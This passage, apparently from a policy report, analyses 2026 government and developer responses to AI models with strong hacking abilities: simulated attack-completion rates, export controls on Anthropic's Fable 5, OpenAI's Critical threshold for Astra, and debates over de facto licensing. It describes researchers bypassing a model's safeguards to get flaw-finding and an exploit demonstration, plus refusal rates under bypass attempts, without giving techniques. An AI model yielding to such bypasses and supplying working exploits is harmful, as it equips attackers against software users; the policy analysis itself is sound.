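| Model | 32-step attack completed | Success per step, if steps were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |

Under the simple formula, cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would double the completion rate. The samples are too small to prove any improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more completed runs about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. This happened without a new model release, so a rule that required tests only at release would have missed it.

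The last row matters more for regulation because a second developer matched Anthropic's April result within weeks. Glasswing could therefore gain time but not keep the capability scarce.

### June: eighteen days or nineteen

Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government testing on 2 June. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that President Trump's adviser David Sacks said officials had agreed the order should apply only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and gave Mythos as his example. A step-change is close to a difference in kind, but the benchmarks for recognising one were to be classified.

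Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

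Accounts of the shutdown give different lengths because they use different end dates or round the figure. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July, after 19. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, following an approval on 26 June. News reports such as Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) rounded the period to about three weeks.

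In the Amazon report that prompted the order, researchers used their bypass to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the uplift over models already available was close to zero.

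Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, but other developers could easily check it because Anthropic named the models. The company also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. By Anthropic's account, then, the department had imposed controls because of a weakness in safeguards that its own specialists rated highly.

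The government's best argument is that the bypass might have given access to more than the researchers had found. Fable 5 had Mythos-level abilities that its filters were meant to restrict, and on the first day officials could not know whether the gap in those filters was small or large. Two weeks of joint work suggested that it was small. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

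There was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would probably score low on the first two. Anthropic also argues that no model can currently resist every bypass, so a standard that required recalling a model over a narrow bypass would stop nearly every release.

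The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement only after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

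### A delay for a model below the line

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced a preview for a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with the government. The newsletter *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer.

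OpenAI tested Sol against its Critical threshold and judged that the model fell below it. Sol found flaws in two web browsers, along with some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the test conditions. On one benchmark it performed about as well as Mythos Preview while using a third as much text, which suggests a more efficient version of an existing capability.

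But OpenAI also described the model as a "step change" in general capability, nearly the phrase Sacks had used. So a model could be below the only published threshold and still meet the government's informal one. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

### August and September: a published threshold at work

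In the next case, OpenAI concluded from its own test that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests.

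On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the designation. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and produced working attacks.

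This is good evidence of a capability that Sol had not shown in June. It is weaker evidence that the capability extends to the "many" systems in OpenAI's threshold, because the expert tests OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not say how many systems would be enough. This gap probably made little difference to what OpenAI did next, because it had already adopted stricter controls when it could not rule out the Critical level.

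OpenAI improved its screening and restricted access at the same time. When it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But if attempts were independent, a persistent attacker would still have about a 50% chance of getting past the refusals within eight tries. OpenAI therefore also relied on filters, account monitoring, and limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers would get these first, and defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

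OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with these limits. Anthropic similarly released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, for vetted users. On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Restricted access, which had begun in April as an emergency measure for one model, had become the usual way to release models with strong hacking abilities.

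### Had a voluntary system become licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now licenses frontier models without a law authorizing it. He starts with the June order's promise that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government took Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI then accepted a delay, and the government gave it a "green light". Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but he thinks the steps together do, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product can hardly treat a request as voluntary.

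On the day of the order, ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the voluntary design but warned that it could turn into gatekeeping. By the end of June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) had both concluded that this had happened.

The description fits Fable 5 almost literally, since Commerce imposed a licence requirement and later dropped it. Whether it fits Sol depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which nobody knows. Two models in one month are also a small sample. OpenAI attributed Astra's delay to its own framework and cited no government request. Conner's claim would be much stronger if officials blocked a developer that had declined to take part, and weaker if they let a developer release a comparable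 model without their agreement.

Conner's (2026) worry about secrecy applies whether or not the testing framework is called "licensing". Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and on 13 October Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. He points out that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay a company while its competitor went ahead, and the public might never learn of it. He has no evidence that they have done either.

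Conner accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Congress had not done so by the beginning of December. Amodei's proposal of 30 November would also put the power to block a model into law, although Anthropic had lost its product for 19 days when the government used such a power against it.

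### Which parts of the approach had failed

OpenAI's Critical level was the only threshold in these decisions that an outsider could have read beforehand. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement, and the government acted on criteria that neither company could look up. OpenAI's threshold had flaws, but it gave the company a reason to pause before release and the public a way to criticise the decision.

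Officials acted outside their own published rules, which was one of two signs that the approach was failing. They had some legal basis for the Fable 5 order, although they stretched it to cover an online service. The Sol request is a better example, because De Mooy could find no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' fear of resisting it.

The other problem was that a safeguard depended on more than one company. Anthropic could choose who used its own model, but not who used GPT-5.5. A common duty for all developers might fix this, so the evidence supports new instruments, such as shared access rules and a public test, but not a new goal, because every step was still meant to keep a dangerous product from the wrong users.

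### What a prewritten trigger would have changed

If the model clause from the previous chapter had been in force in April, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have triggered its screening test. Even if Anthropic had given notice only on the day of the announcement, the evaluator's report would have been due by 6 June, three days before Fable 5 came out. The full test would also have used a defended network, which would have answered the question that AISI's range left open.

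If Mythos Preview had been over the threshold, Anthropic's plans would have changed little, because the clause requires roughly what Glasswing did. OpenAI's would have changed more, because GPT-5.5 and Sol would have faced the same screen and, if they failed the full test, the same limits on access. OpenAI would have known the criteria before planning Sol's launch and could have appealed.

The clause would have been much less help with the Amazon report. It restricts who may use a dangerous capability but doesn't cover what happens when someone bypasses the filter that enforces the restriction. Legislators should add a rule for bypasses. It could use Anthropic's four criteria to give a developer a fixed time to repair a minor bypass, and allow immediate suspension only if the bypass gave unverified users something they could not get from models already available.

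Its appeal would also have been too slow, because it could take 44 days, more than twice as long as the shutdown lasted. For a model that hundreds of millions of people already use, a court or panel would need to hear the case within days.

The government may already have the main component of a trigger. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order's benchmark could support a mandatory system, even though the order rejects one. De Mooy cites export-control rules as a precedent for making the threshold public. Those rules have long stated the encryption strength at which duties begin, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

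### The case for improvising

The strongest defence of the officials is that a good trigger could not have existed yet. A law written in 2025 would probably have used training compute, or a test that Mythos Preview had already made too easy, and nobody had agreed how to rate a bypass. Waiting for Congress would have meant doing nothing for months while the industry repaired thousands of flaws. Officials can also reverse a mistaken suspension within days, but not the theft or misuse of a capability. By improvising, people also learned things that no drafter knew in April, including how to limit access by user and what a standard for bypasses should measure.

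This is a good defence of Glasswing, which did the public little harm and gave defenders a head start, but a weaker one of the Fable 5 order. Even if officials thought missing a real danger was a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, which would justify acting on a 0.1% chance of danger, they should first have made any quick check that could change that estimate. The obvious check was whether older models could find the same flaws. Anthropic said in its statement that same day that they could, so the check need not have taken long, and officials could have asked for it before sending the letter.

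Urgency also becomes a weaker explanation over time. In June officials had days to respond to something new. By October they had a finished framework, two completed cases and a published example from OpenAI of a possible threshold. Yet companies still had no public text specifying which models the government would want to see.
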